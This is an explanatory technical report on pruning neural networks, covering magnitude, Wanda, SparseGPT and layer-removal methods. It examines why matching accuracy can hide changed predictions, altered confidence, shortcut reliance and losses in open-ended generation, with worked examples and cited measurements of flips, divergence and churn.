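# Prediction stability and right-for-the-wrong-reasons behaviour in pruned neural networks

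## Pruning and what an accuracy score leaves out

Pruning removes weights or larger parts from a neural network so that it needs less memory and computation to run. *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (Hoefler, Alistarh and colleagues, 2021) surveyed more than 300 papers and concluded that current methods can shrink a network by a factor of 10 to 100 without significant loss of accuracy. Researchers usually support such claims by running the original and pruned networks on the same benchmark questions and comparing their accuracy, the share of questions each gets right. Two networks with the same accuracy can still differ in which questions they get right, which input features produce their answers and how confident they are. These differences matter when a company replaces the original network with a pruned one in a running system, because its users receive individual answers rather than averages.

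### From an input to a prediction

A neural network is a function f(x; w), where x is the input and w stands for the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The input passes through the network layer by layer. Each layer multiplies the incoming values by its weights, adds up the products and applies a simple non-linear function. The last layer produces one score for each possible answer.

Suppose an image classifier with three possible answers gives a photograph the scores 2.0 for "horse", 1.0 for "car" and 0.1 for "boat". The softmax function turns these into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total, which gives about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. The prediction is the answer with the highest probability, "horse", and 0.66 is the model's confidence in it. The margin is the gap between the top answer and the runner-up, which here is 1.0 in raw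 scores or 0.42 in probabilities. A language model does the same calculation, but its possible answers are all the tokens (words and pieces of words) in its vocabulary.

The prediction depends only on which score is highest. If a change to the weights lowered the horse score to 1.3 and left the others unchanged, the prediction would still be "horse", but with a probability of 0.49. If the horse score fell to 0.9, the prediction would become "car".

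### Choosing what to remove

Developers prune a network by scoring the importance of each weight, neuron or layer and removing those with the lowest scores. The original network is the dense model, and what remains is the pruned model. Sparsity is the share of weights removed, so a model at 90% sparsity keeps one weight in ten. Software can delete a whole layer, but it normally sets a single weight to zero instead of deleting it. The effect is the same because the weight's product with its input then contributes nothing, as Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) explain in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*. Developers may then train the remaining weights further to repair the damage, or leave them as they are.

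The simplest importance score is size. Magnitude pruning removes the weights closest to zero, and Zhu and Gupta (2017), in *To prune, or not to prune*, build it into training. They give each layer a mask, a grid of zeros and ones in the shape of the layer's weights. At regular intervals the software sorts the weights by absolute value and masks the smallest, which then take no part in the computation and receive no updates. Sparsity rises from a starting value s_i to a target s_f along the curve

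s_t = s_f + (s_i − s_f) · (1 − (t − t₀)/(nΔt))³

where t is the current training step, t₀ the step at which pruning starts, n the number of pruning steps and Δt the interval between them. Most of the removal comes early, while redundant weights are plentiful: on the way from 0 to 87.5%, sparsity has already reached about 77% at the halfway point. The training between cuts lets the remaining weights compensate. InceptionV3, an image classifier with 27.1 million weights, scored 78.1% when dense, 78.0% at 50% sparsity and 74.6% at 87.5%. MobileNet, a network designed to be compact from the outset, had less to spare and fell from 70.6% to 61.8% at 90% sparsity. A dense MobileNet with the same number of non-zero weights reached only 50.6%, however, which is the practical argument for training a large network and pruning it afterwards.

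Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, found that a pruned network can be trained alone from the start if it has the right starting values. They initialise a network at random, train it, remove the smallest weights and reset the rest to their initial values. They call the resulting sparse network a winning ticket if it then reaches the original's test accuracy in no more training iterations. On small image networks, they found winning tickets with 10–20% of the original weights or fewer, most successfully by repeating the cycle of training, pruning and resetting. The same sparse networks did far worse with new random starting values. The hypothesis defines success by test accuracy, and a winning ticket is trained separately from the original network, so it can meet the definition even if the images it classifies correctly differ from those the original gets right.

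Large language models made retraining too expensive for most purposes, and researchers turned to one-shot pruning, which removes weights from a finished model in a single pass. Magnitude pruning does badly here. On OPT-175B, an open language model with 175 billion weights, Frantar and Alistarh (2023), in *SparseGPT*, found that it preserved accuracy only up to 10% sparsity and collapsed beyond 30%. Their own method, SparseGPT, treats each layer as a separate fitting problem. It runs a small set of sample texts through the model (researchers call these calibration data, a term that has nothing to do with calibrated confidence) and looks for a mask M and adjusted weights Ŵ that keep the quantity

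‖WX − (M ⊙ Ŵ)X‖²

small. W holds the layer's original weights, X its inputs, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. When the algorithm removes a weight, it changes others in the same row to make up for the loss. SparseGPT took OPT-175B to 50–60% sparsity with minor loss of accuracy.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, omit the adjustment. Their method, Wanda, scores each weight by its absolute value times the norm of its input over the calibration data, |W_ij| · ‖X_j‖, and removes the lowest-scoring share of the weights that feed each output. They include the input because a few internal features in large language models take values about 100 times the typical size, so a small weight can carry a large signal.

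A neuron with two weights, 0.2 and 0.8, shows the difference. The calibration data has four tokens, and the first input is always 10 and the second always 0.5. The output for each token is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 2.4. The input norms across the four tokens are √(4 × 10²) = 20 and √(4 × 0.5²) = 1.

| Weight | Input norm | Magnitude score | Wanda score | Output without this weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
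| 0.2 | 20 | 0.2 | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.0 |

Magnitude pruning removes the weight of 0.2, which lowers the output from 2.4 to 0.4, while Wanda removes the weight of 0.8, which lowers it only to 2.0.

The advantage carries over to whole models. Sun and colleagues measured mean accuracy (in per cent) on seven tasks, with no retraining, for models of Meta's LLaMA family at 50% sparsity:

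| Model | Dense | Magnitude | SparseGPT | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 59.99 | 46.94 | 54.94 | 54.21 |
| LLaMA 65B | 66.97 | 62.74 | 66.30 | 66.67 |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 67.08 | 60.93 | 67.28 | 67.03 |

The 7-billion-weight model loses five points or more under every pruning method. Removing half the weights from the 70-billion-weight model hardly changes its average score, which rises by a fifth of a point with SparseGPT.

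Zeros scattered through a matrix save little time on ordinary processors, however. Structured pruning removes whole units instead. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, did this with attention heads, the parallel components through which a language model weights different parts of its input, and found that a large percentage could go without a significant effect on performance. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, remove entire layers. They find the block of consecutive layers whose output differs least in direction from its input, cut it out, join the ends and optionally "heal" the model with a little further training. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of four-option exam questions, stayed roughly flat until 45–55% of the layers were gone in the Llama-2 models, but only until about 20% in the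 Qwen models, and then dropped sharply to the level of guessing. (The healed versions also had their weights quantized to 4 bits, so their curves reflect two kinds of compression.)

Gromov and colleagues found that any amount of pruning harmed performance on tests of mathematical and commonsense reasoning. *Pruning Laws for Large Language Models* (2025) reports the opposite pattern, with question answering declining sharply and reasoning staying relatively stable. The two studies may well classify benchmarks differently, but their disagreement is a reason to read "no loss of accuracy" as a statement about the particular test used.

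Pruning is also easy to confuse with two other ways of compressing a model. Quantization keeps the weights but stores them at lower precision, for instance in 4 bits instead of 16. Distillation trains a smaller network to reproduce the outputs of a larger one. Developers combine the techniques. For example, *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026) describes a Polish language model made by structured pruning and distillation.

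### What the average leaves open

Accuracy is the number of correct predictions divided by the number of inputs. To see what can happen beneath it, take 1,000 questions of which the dense and the pruned model each answer 800 correctly. The numbers are invented:

| | Pruned model right | Pruned model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Dense model right** | 740 | 60 |
| **Dense model wrong** | 60 | 140 |

The change in accuracy is the number of answers that go from wrong to right, minus the number that go from right to wrong, divided by the total. Here 60 answers change in each direction, so accuracy stays at 80%. The 120 inputs whose correctness changes are called flips, and accuracy alone only loosely limits their number. If both models score 80% on 1,000 inputs, there could be no flips, or as many as 400 if pruning corrected all 200 old errors and introduced 200 new ones. Predictions can also change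 on the 140 inputs that both models get wrong. If the pruned model gives a different wrong answer on 50 of them, 170 predictions have changed in all. Prediction stability, the share of inputs on which the pruned model repeats the dense model's prediction, is then 83%.

Such cancellation occurs in practice. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, studied mostly quantized models and found that 5% or more of the answers could flip while accuracy changed by 2% or less. The changes can also be uneven. Hooker and colleagues found that pruning image classifiers disproportionately harms a narrow set of images. These include what they call pruning identified exemplars, images for which the most common prediction differs between a group of dense models and a group of pruned ones.

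Pruning can change a model's confidence without changing its predictions. In the earlier example, "horse" remained the top answer while its probability fell from 0.66 to 0.49. A system that accepts answers above 0.6 and passes the rest to a human reviewer would accept this answer before pruning and send it for review afterwards, even though accuracy was unchanged. In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026) removed attention layers from five language models and found that calibration, the match between confidence and the actual rate of correct answers, often got worse while accuracy held. They measured this with expected calibration error, which averages the mismatch over bands of confidence.

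### Right for the wrong reasons

A model can also get the right answer from the wrong part of the input. The standard example comes from PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) used it to compare a neural network with an older kind of model that summarises local image features in Fisher vectors. The two performed almost equally well on horses. Average precision, which measures how well a model ranks the images that contain a horse above the rest, was 81.60% for the network and 80.45% for the Fisher-vector model.

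The researchers then computed attribution maps, which estimate how much each part of an image contributed to the prediction. The network's map highlighted the horse and rider. For some images, the other model's map instead highlighted a copyright tag in the lower left corner, which appeared in about a fifth of the horse photographs. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the organisers had collected the images automatically from the photo-sharing site Flickr, where horse pictures were very often watermarked, and nobody noticed the tags for years.

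An attribution map is only an estimate, so Lapuschkin and colleagues tested theirs by editing the pictures. The Fisher-vector model stopped classifying a horse photograph as a horse when they erased the tag, and classified a sports car as a horse when they pasted the tag onto its picture. Erasing the tag left the neural network's prediction virtually unchanged.

A cue like this, which accompanies the right answer in the data but doesn't make it right, is called a shortcut. A model is right for the wrong reasons when it relies on a shortcut to get the correct answer, so the answer fails when the cue is absent or misleading. This description applies to single answers more than to whole models. The Fisher-vector model, for example, had to classify the four-fifths of horse pictures without a tag by other features, including the hurdles on show-jumping courses. Researchers also call this "Clever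 Hans" behaviour, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic around 1900 but was actually reading its master's body language.

Neural networks can have the same fault. The network that passed the horse test classified aeroplanes partly by the strips of plain blue that preprocessing had added to make the images square. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) describes a different network, trained on the same photographs, for which the horse watermark did receive high relevance, though this evidence comes from an attribution map rather than an edited image. A user who has no tagged pictures to test with may not notice the fault. *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks* (Linhardt, Müller and Montavon, 2023) sets up this situation deliberately. On clean data the flawed model is accurate and its attribution maps look sensible, but it starts making errors when it is given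 pictures of cats that carry the tag.

### A faithful copy and a good model

Whether a pruned model is faithful to the dense one is a separate question from whether it is good. A faithful model gives the dense model's predictions, on the same grounds and with similar confidence. A good model is right, for reasons that will hold on new inputs, and is confident to the degree that its record justifies. (Tropeano and colleagues use "faithfulness" in another sense, for how accurately an explanation reflects the workings of the model it explains.)

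Dutta and colleagues similarly distinguish capability metrics, such as accuracy, from distance metrics, which compare the compressed model with the original. They argue for using distance metrics because a compressed model should be a drop-in replacement for the original, though they grant that accuracy might be enough when the eventual task closely matches the benchmark.

Pruning methods have different objectives. SparseGPT is designed to preserve the dense layer's outputs and doesn't use correct answers, so it favours faithfulness to the dense model, at least on the calibration texts. Zhu and Gupta retrain on labelled data, which adjusts the remaining weights towards the correct answer whether or not the dense model gave it. Published comparisons report both kinds of result as accuracy.

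A pruned model can become more accurate by departing from the original model's predictions. When Tropeano and colleagues removed one attention layer from Llama-2 7B, its accuracy on Rotten Tomatoes, a set of film reviews to classify as positive or negative, rose from 62.3% to 78.0%. For accuracy to rise that much, at least 15.7% of the answers must have changed from wrong to right. The same removal left accuracy at about 49% on SST-2, another sentiment test, so the gain was hardly a general improvement in judging sentiment.

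Conversely, a perfectly faithful copy of the Fisher-vector horse classifier would classify the tagged sports car as a horse. Its prediction stability would be 100%, and it would keep all of the original's wrong reasons. A pruned version that classified the picture as a car would be less faithful to the original but better on that picture. Linhardt and colleagues prune to cause such departures, by weakening the parts of a network that a user's clean images seldom activate.

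## How answers change while accuracy holds

Accuracy can stay the same after pruning only if newly correct answers make up for newly wrong ones. In many measurements the two are nearly equal, because compression mostly changes the answers the dense model was least sure of, and a large share of those were wrong to begin with. If compression changed answers at random, losses would usually exceed gains. Most models have more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct, and on a question with four options, any change to a right answer produces an error, while a random change to a wrong answer has only a one in three chance of being correct.

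### An example with 1,000 questions

In an invented example with rates close to measured ones, a dense model answers 600 of 1,000 four-option questions correctly. Pruning changes 36 of the correct answers and 72 of the wrong ones. Half of those 72 become correct, so the pruned model also gets 600 right, even though 108 answers have changed.

| | Dense model right (600) | Dense model wrong (400) |
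|---|---|---|
| Same answer after pruning | 564 | 328 |
| Changes to the right option | – | 36 |
| Changes to a wrong option | 36 | 36 |

The pruned model gets 564 + 36 = 600 questions right, so accuracy stays at 60%. Correctness changes on 72 questions, a flip rate of 7.2%. On another 36 questions, one wrong answer replaces another, so 108 predictions change in total (10.8%) and prediction stability is 89.2%.

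Gains and losses balance because wrong answers are three times as likely to change as right ones (18% against 6%), and half of the changed wrong answers become right. If only a third became right, pruning would correct 24 answers and make 36 right answers wrong, and accuracy would fall to 58.8%.

### Why small margins change first

A small shift in probabilities changes answers mainly where the margin between the top two options is small. Suppose a model gives the four options of one question probabilities of 0.45, 0.41, 0.08 and 0.06, a margin of 0.04. If pruning moves 0.03 from the first option to the second, their probabilities become 0.42 and 0.44, and the answer changes. If the top option instead has 0.90 and the runner-up 0.05, the same shift leaves the answer unchanged.

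Dutta and colleagues checked both halves of this explanation on chat models from the Llama2 and Yi families. On MMLU, Llama2-70b's average margin was 0.758 when its answer was right and 0.434 when it was wrong, and the other four models had similar gaps. When they quantized Llama2-70b to 4 bits, the answers with low margins were the most likely to change. The gap was much smaller for Llama2-7b on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, where its average margin was 0.042 for right answers and 0.039 for wrong ones.

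The margin also helps explain why wrong answers that change become correct more than a third of the time. When a model narrowly chooses a wrong option, it has often scored the right one almost as high.

### What Dutta and colleagues measured

In their quantization tests, they took five chat models with 16-bit weights as the reference, applied six schemes and compared the answers on seven benchmarks. The table gives the MMLU results for one 4-bit scheme from the Bitsandbytes library, in per cent (the accuracy change is in percentage points):

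| Model | Original accuracy | Accuracy change | Flips | All changed answers | Right answers changed | Wrong answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7b | 47.21 | −1.51 | 10.65 | 16.63 | 12.8 | 19.9 |
| Llama2-13b | 53.54 | −1.31 | 8.09 | 12.58 | 8.7 | 16.9 |
| Llama2-70b | 63.17 | −0.78 | 5.65 | 8.08 | 5.0 | 13.2 |
| Yi-6b | 62.95 | −2.07 | 10.90 | 15.37 | 10.3 | 23.9 |
| Yi-34b | 74.89 | −1.57 | 7.44 | 9.38 | 6.0 | 19.4 |

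By these figures, Llama2-70b lost about 32 right answers per 1,000 questions, gained about 24, and exchanged about 24 wrong answers for other wrong ones. Half of the wrong answers that changed became right, as in the invented example. All five models lost slightly more right answers than they gained, so their accuracy fell a little. However, an 8-bit version of Yi-6b exactly matched the original's accuracy on MMLU with 3.62% flips, and a 4-bit version of Llama2-70b did so on Winogrande, a test of pronoun resolution, with 5.84%.

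Careful and crude schemes also had similar accuracy. On Llama2-13b, GPTQ quantization changed MMLU accuracy by +0.07 points with 8-bit weights and −0.14 points with 4-bit weights, but the 8-bit version had 0.43% flips and the 4-bit version had 6.49%. Larger models generally had fewer flips than smaller ones, and easier tests had fewer than harder ones, as expected from the margins.

Their pruning results support the same conclusion, though they come from fewer models and tasks. When they pruned Llama2-13b with Wanda, flips on MMLU rose steadily with the share of weights removed, while accuracy barely changed. When they dropped the model's last layers, flips rose almost in proportion to the number of layers dropped. SliceGPT, which deletes rows and columns from the weight matrices, produced a significant number of flips even at very low sparsity. They examined margins only under quantization,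 so the explanation for pruned models rests partly on analogy with quantized ones.

Perplexity, a common measure of language models, can also hide such changes. It is based on the average log-probability a model gives to the actual next token of a text, so a loss on one token can offset a gain on another. When Dutta and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 5 to the log-probabilities of Llama2-13b, perplexity stayed at 5.70, but the share of tokens where the model's top choice was correct fell from 61.3% to 21.5%. They acknowledge that real compression may not behave like this noise.

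### Comparing whole distributions

Two standard quantities also capture shifts in probability that leave the top answer unchanged. If the dense model gives possible answer v the probability p(v) and the pruned model gives it q(v), then

KL divergence = Σ p(v) · log( p(v) / q(v) )

total variation = ½ Σ | p(v) − q(v) |

Both sums run over all possible answers, and both are zero when the distributions are identical. Total variation is the amount of probability that has moved from some answers to others, so it lies between 0 and 1. KL divergence is an average of log-ratios, weighted by the dense model's probabilities. It is measured in nats and has no upper limit.

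Lowering the horse score of the photograph in the previous section shows how they behave:

| Horse score lowered by | Probability of "horse" | Total variation | KL divergence | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.66 | 0 | 0 | horse |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.169 | 0.058 | horse |
| 1.1 | 0.39 | 0.268 | 0.146 | car |

The larger shift is 1.6 times the smaller one. Total variation grows by the same factor, but KL divergence grows by a factor of 2.5, roughly 1.6 squared.

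Researchers scored compressed language models against their originals before the work on flips. In *Beyond Preserved Accuracy*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) defined label loyalty as accuracy computed with the original model's predictions treated as the correct answers, which is the same as prediction stability. They also defined probability loyalty as 1 − √JS, where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL divergence that is always finite. They argued that a company should know how far its production model differs from the one its developers tested.

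They tested compressed versions of BERT, an early language model, on MNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. All figures are in per cent:

| Version of BERT | Accuracy | Label loyalty | Probability loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.5 | 100 | 100 |
| 45% of attention heads pruned | 80.9 | 87.8 | 85.5 |
| The same, then fine-tuned on the task | 83.2 | 89.1 | 85.5 |
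| The same, then trained on the original's outputs | 84.2 | 93.3 | 93.0 |
| 8-bit quantization, no retraining | 80.7 | 89.6 | 80.8 |

The best pruned version came within 0.3 points of the original's accuracy but gave a different label on 6.7% of inputs. The two versions that took the least compute had almost equal accuracy, but the quantized one matched the original's labels more often and its probabilities less closely. Fine-tuning on the correct labels recovered 2.3 points of accuracy but only 1.3 points of label loyalty (the share of inputs given the same label as the original), whereas training on the original's outputs raised both, as one would expect from the different targets.

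### From KL divergence to changed tokens

Dutta and colleagues proposed KL divergence as a metric alongside flips, and the two ranked their quantized models almost identically on MMLU (a rank correlation of 0.981). But a developer can't work out from a correlation how many decisions change at a given divergence. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, measured this on 802 altered copies of 19 open models with 1 to 72 billion weights. She counted 211 pruned copies (66 by magnitude, 61 with Wanda, 60 with SparseGPT and 24 by removing layers), 518 quantized copies and 73 with random noise added to the weights.

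She compares the models one token at a time. For most of the texts, the dense model generates a continuation of a prompt, always choosing its most probable token. Both models then process that continuation, and she records their probabilities for the next token at each position. This method, called teacher forcing, keeps the two models on identical text, so an early disagreement can't cause later ones. She averages KL divergence and total variation over all positions. She counts a flip wherever the two models' most probable tokens differ, whether or not either token is correct. This report calls these "token flips" to distinguish them from the flips in correctness discussed so far.

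Token flips grow roughly with the square root of KL divergence, for reasons that take four steps.

1. Pruning shifts the score of every token a little, and so shifts the margin between the top two. Here the margin is the gap in raw scores. Doubling the disturbance doubles the shift.
2. A token flips when its margin shrinks by more than its own size. Suppose margins near zero are evenly spread, with 10% of positions per unit of margin. A typical shift of 0.2 can then reach 2% of positions. Half of the shifts widen the margin instead of narrowing it, so about 1% of tokens flip. A shift of 0.4 reaches 4% of positions and flips 2%. Token flips are therefore proportional to the size of the shift.
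3. KL divergence is zero when nothing changes and can never be negative, so "no change" is the bottom of a smooth valley. Close to the bottom such a curve rises with the square of the distance, and doubling the shift makes KL divergence about four times as large.
4. If KL divergence grows as the square of the shift and token flips grow in proportion to it, token flips grow as the square root of KL divergence.

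In symbols, with ρ for the density of margins near zero and d for the average size of the margin shift,

token flips ≈ ρ · d / 2, KL ≈ c · d², and so token flips ≈ constant · √KL.

A method with a quarter of the KL divergence of another therefore still changes about half as many tokens. The measurements support this argument fairly well. Felicio fitted a separate curve for each combination of model and text type, and the exponents averaged between 0.48 and 0.53 depending on the text. The assumption that half the shifts narrow the margin also held, with a share of 50.4% among tokens with small margins. No compression method stood out, so the margin explanation extends to pruning.

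The constant is the weak point, since it varied fourfold across models and texts. This is mainly because researchers average KL divergence over all tokens before taking the square root. Consider two texts with an average KL divergence of 0.04. In the first, every token has 0.04, so every square root is 0.2. In the second, a quarter of the tokens have 0.16 and the rest have zero, so the square roots average only 0.1 and the text has about half as many token flips. Something like this happens with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Models are nearly certain of most tokens in a worked solution, so a few uncertain tokens account for most of the divergence.

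### Why total variation converts almost one to one

Total variation needs no such constant. Over the 802 copies, the ratio of token flips to total variation had a median of 1.05, and 95% of the copies fell between 0.89 and 1.29. So a total variation of 0.03 means about 3% of the top tokens have changed.

In the simplest case, only two tokens compete, with probabilities p and 1 − p. A small shift d in their margin moves about p(1 − p) · d of probability from one to the other, which is the total variation at this position. It is largest at a tie, where p(1 − p) is a quarter, and almost zero when p is close to 1. Most of the total variation therefore comes from near-ties, as do the token flips. The factor p(1 − p) is the rate at which p rises as the margin widens. Since p rises from ½ at a tie to 1 at certainty, summing this factor over evenly spread margins gives exactly ½. Average total variation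 is then ρ · d / 2, the same expression as for token flips.

Real models differ from this case in two ways. Large margins are rarer than an even spread would give, which raises the ratio above one, and tokens outside the top two also gain and lose probability, which lowers it. Felicio found that the two effects largely cancel because a model that spreads its probability over many tokens shows both. The ratio was 1.00 on GSM8K and 1.21 on natural text.

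The ratio is not guaranteed to hold. She proves only that the top token cannot change unless total variation at that position is at least half the margin in probabilities. In the horse example the margin was 0.42, so a total variation of 0.169 was too small to change the prediction, but 0.268 was large enough and did change it. Averaged over a text, that bound would permit several times more token flips than compression produces. The near-equality holds because most methods disturb the scores in much the same way as random noise.

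The choice of measure matters most when comparing published results. Felicio took pairs of copies whose token-flip rates differed by at least 10% and counted how often the copy with more token flips had the lower divergence. Within one model and one text, this happened in only 0.2% of pairs for KL divergence. Across different models and texts, it happened in 10.8% of pairs for KL divergence and 1.3% for total variation.

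### Where the conversion breaks down

Both relations assume small disturbances. The square-root rule held up to a KL divergence of about 0.25 nats, then increasingly underestimated how often the top token changed. It failed completely when weights were stored in 2 bits, where 94–100% of the top tokens changed, although the total variation ratio stayed within 25% of its usual value. Pruning tends to cause relatively large disturbances, since most of the pruned copies had KL divergences above 0.1 nats.

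The common KL curve also fit poorly on computer code. Before generating a set of Python solutions, Felicio registered a prediction that every compression method would stay within 5.5% of the curve, but the prediction failed for all eight models she tried. Half-sparse models were among those that departed most, with a median of 21% more token flips than the curve implied for SparseGPT and 12% more for Wanda. The ratio for total variation stayed between 0.98 and 1.05 on those eight models, but it fell to 0.91 on code for Mistral-Nemo, one of three models she added in a later test.

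Removing layers produced about 5% fewer token flips than other methods at the same KL divergence, though this result is based on only 24 copies. The score changes from removing layers apparently resemble random noise less than those from other methods.

A more basic limit is that a token can change without changing the answer. Replacing "therefore" with "so" doesn't affect the solution to a mathematics problem, but changing a digit can make it wrong. Felicio compared two pruned copies of Gemma-3-4B that had the same KL divergence on GSM8K, 0.10 nats, and nearly the same rate of token flips. Magnitude pruning had lowered accuracy by 33.3 points, while Wanda had raised it by 4.8. Her measurements also can't capture how disagreements build up when a model continues from its own text, because teacher forcing returns both models to the dense model's text at every step.

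### Whether flips matter if accuracy holds

If 36 users get a newly wrong answer and 36 others a newly right one, the number of mistakes stays the same, and the count is no reason to prefer the old mistakes to the new ones. A developer might therefore argue that flips are harmless as long as accuracy holds. Dutta and colleagues accept part of this argument, describing flips as only a warning of changed behaviour, which may or may not lead to worse performance in use. Some disagreement also appears without any pruning, for instance between two training runs, so a flip rate means little without that baseline rate of disagreement for comparison.

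The reply works when users ask the same kind of question as the benchmark and all mistakes are equally serious. It fails for systems that need the dense model's outputs reproduced exactly, such as those that reuse stored answers or test a new version against the old one. In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes tokens and a larger model accepts or rejects them, so each rejection slows generation, whichever model's token is better.

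Gains may also be worth less than the losses they offset. In *Are We Evaluating VLM Token Pruning Right?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied models that answer questions about images. They pruned the input by discarding pieces of the image, and left the weights unchanged. When Qwen3-VL-8B kept 20% of the pieces, 8.85% of its answers went from right to wrong and 7.76% went from wrong to right, so accuracy fell by only about 1.1 percentage points. They then examined questions that LLaVA-1.5 got right only after pruning, whichever pieces were randomly discarded. A control that saw only the text also answered about 45% of these questions correctly when the pruned model kept 196 pieces, and 76% when it kept 16. Many of the gains thus seem to come from guessing without the image. The experiment didn't test whether removing weights has the same effect.

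The broadest argument against the reply is that users mostly want language models to produce text, whereas most benchmarks behind claims of preserved accuracy ask a model to choose among a few options. Dutta and colleagues had GPT-4 grade their quantized models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations scored out of ten. Llama2-70b fell from 7.43 to between 6.80 and 7.23, depending on the quantization scheme, although its MMLU accuracy had dropped by less than a point. Among the larger models, those with more flips on MMLU tended to lose more on MT-Bench. Some smaller models scored higher after quantization, which the researchers attribute to noise in the grading.

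The closest test of pruning itself is in *The Benchmark Illusion* (Wen, Sun and colleagues, 2026). They pruned Qwen3-8B to 50% sparsity with Wanda and asked it the same questions with four answer options and with none. The questions came from TyDiQA, a multilingual dataset, and each came with a passage containing the answer. Multiple-choice accuracy fell from 90.0% to 86.8%, while accuracy without options, measured on a subset of the questions, fell from 46.9% to 37.8%. For about 28% of the questions that the dense model had answered correctly in both formats, the pruned model could still pick the right option but could no longer produce the answer without options.

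Small margins explain much of this too. On those questions, the first token of the right answer had a median rank of 3.5 in the pruned model's probabilities. A multiple-choice question has only four options, but in open text the model chooses among some 150,000 tokens, and it misses the right answer if just two or three of them are slightly more probable. When Wen and colleagues sampled ten answers per question instead of taking the model's top choice, the right answer appeared for 56.3% of questions after pruning, compared with 57.0% before.

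Their scoring probably overstates the loss somewhat, because it checks whether the model's text contains the reference answer. In their running example, the dense model dates the discovery of the Azores to "Around 1427" and the pruned model to "the 15th century". They count the second answer as wrong, although it is only vaguer. The pattern also depends on the model. The smaller Qwen3 models lost at least as much on multiple choice as in open text, so a multiple-choice benchmark would have revealed the damage.

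Removing layers can do far more harm to generated text. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *ShortOPD*, cut 4 of the 36 layers from Qwen3-4B-Instruct without retraining. The table gives the percentage of problems solved:

| Test | Dense, one attempt | Pruned, one attempt | Pruned, best of 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 88.1 | 49.0 | 91.2 |
| MATH500 (harder mathematics) | 89.4 | 17.7 | 58.6 |
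| HumanEval (programming) | 75.0 | 2.7 | 20.1 |
| MBPP (programming) | 80.5 | 6.6 | 35.0 |

The last column does not measure usable performance, since a user would have to know which of the 64 attempts was right. It does show that the model could still produce many correct solutions that were no longer its top answers.

A model that writes long answers can also fail by never finishing, which a four-option test can't detect. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) tests pruned versions of a reasoning model with 1.5 billion weights on problems that the dense model had solved. Of the harder MATH-500 problems in that set, the version at 10% sparsity still solved 89%. At 50% sparsity, the model solved 68%, finished with a wrong answer on 13% and never finished reasoning on 19%. At 60% sparsity, it failed to finish on 72%.

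These results are stronger evidence against relying on multiple-choice accuracy than for using flips. A developer can test whether a pruned model still writes correct answers by having it write some and checking them. Flips are useful earlier, because they take no more computation than accuracy does and can reveal a change in behaviour while the benchmark score is still steady.

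## Separating pruning from ordinary variation

Some of the answers that change after pruning might have changed without it. Two networks with the same architecture and training data disagree on some inputs, and a few of a single network's answers can change when the computer processes its inputs in larger batches, even though the weights are fixed. A developer needs to know the level of this background disagreement, called the noise floor, before attributing a changed answer to pruning.

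### Churn between retrained models

Research on this problem began with companies that regularly replace their models with newer versions. *Launch and Iterate* (Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues, 2016) defined churn as the percentage of inputs on which two models' predictions differ. Prediction stability is the percentage on which they agree, so 8% churn means 92% stability.

In their example, an old classifier has 90% accuracy and a new one has 91%. If the new one keeps every correct answer and fixes one error per 100 inputs, churn is 1%. If it fixes all the old errors but makes new ones on 9% of inputs, churn is 19%. High churn also makes the improvement harder to prove. A developer who labels only the inputs on which the two classifiers disagree needs about 10 labels in the low-churn case, because the new classifier is correct on all of them. In the high-churn case it is correct on only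 10 in 19, and the developer needs almost 1,000 labels.

The successive models in that study also differed in their training data and input features, so their churn was partly deliberate. Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021), in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, kept the data and architecture fixed and trained each image classifier ten times. All figures are in per cent:

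| Test set | Accuracy | Churn | Churn among correctly classified images | Churn among misclassified images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 94.0 | 5.7 | 2.6 | 53.8 |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 76.0 | 15.2 | 5.9 | 44.8 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 73.3 | 26.8 | 11.4 | 68.8 |

Accuracy typically varied by only 0.1 or 0.2 points between runs. Two models can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so churn can't exceed the sum of their error rates. That limit is about 12% for CIFAR-10 and 48% for ImageNet. Measured churn was nearly half the limit on CIFAR-10 and about a third of it on ImageNet.

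To find the causes of churn, Bhojanapalli and colleagues trained a smaller network on CIFAR-10 and varied which sources of randomness they held constant. When they held none constant, churn on a CPU was 8.0%.

| Held constant between runs | Churn on CPU | Churn on GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the training data | 7.9% | 7.7% |
| Starting weights | 5.7% | 5.9% |
| Both | 0.0% | 3.7% |

The remaining 3.7% comes from the graphics processor (GPU). GPUs add many numbers in parallel, in an order that can vary from run to run, and round each partial sum. With rounding to three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 gives 100 when added from left to right, but 101 when the two small numbers are added first. These differences accumulate during training, and the weights diverged within 100 steps.

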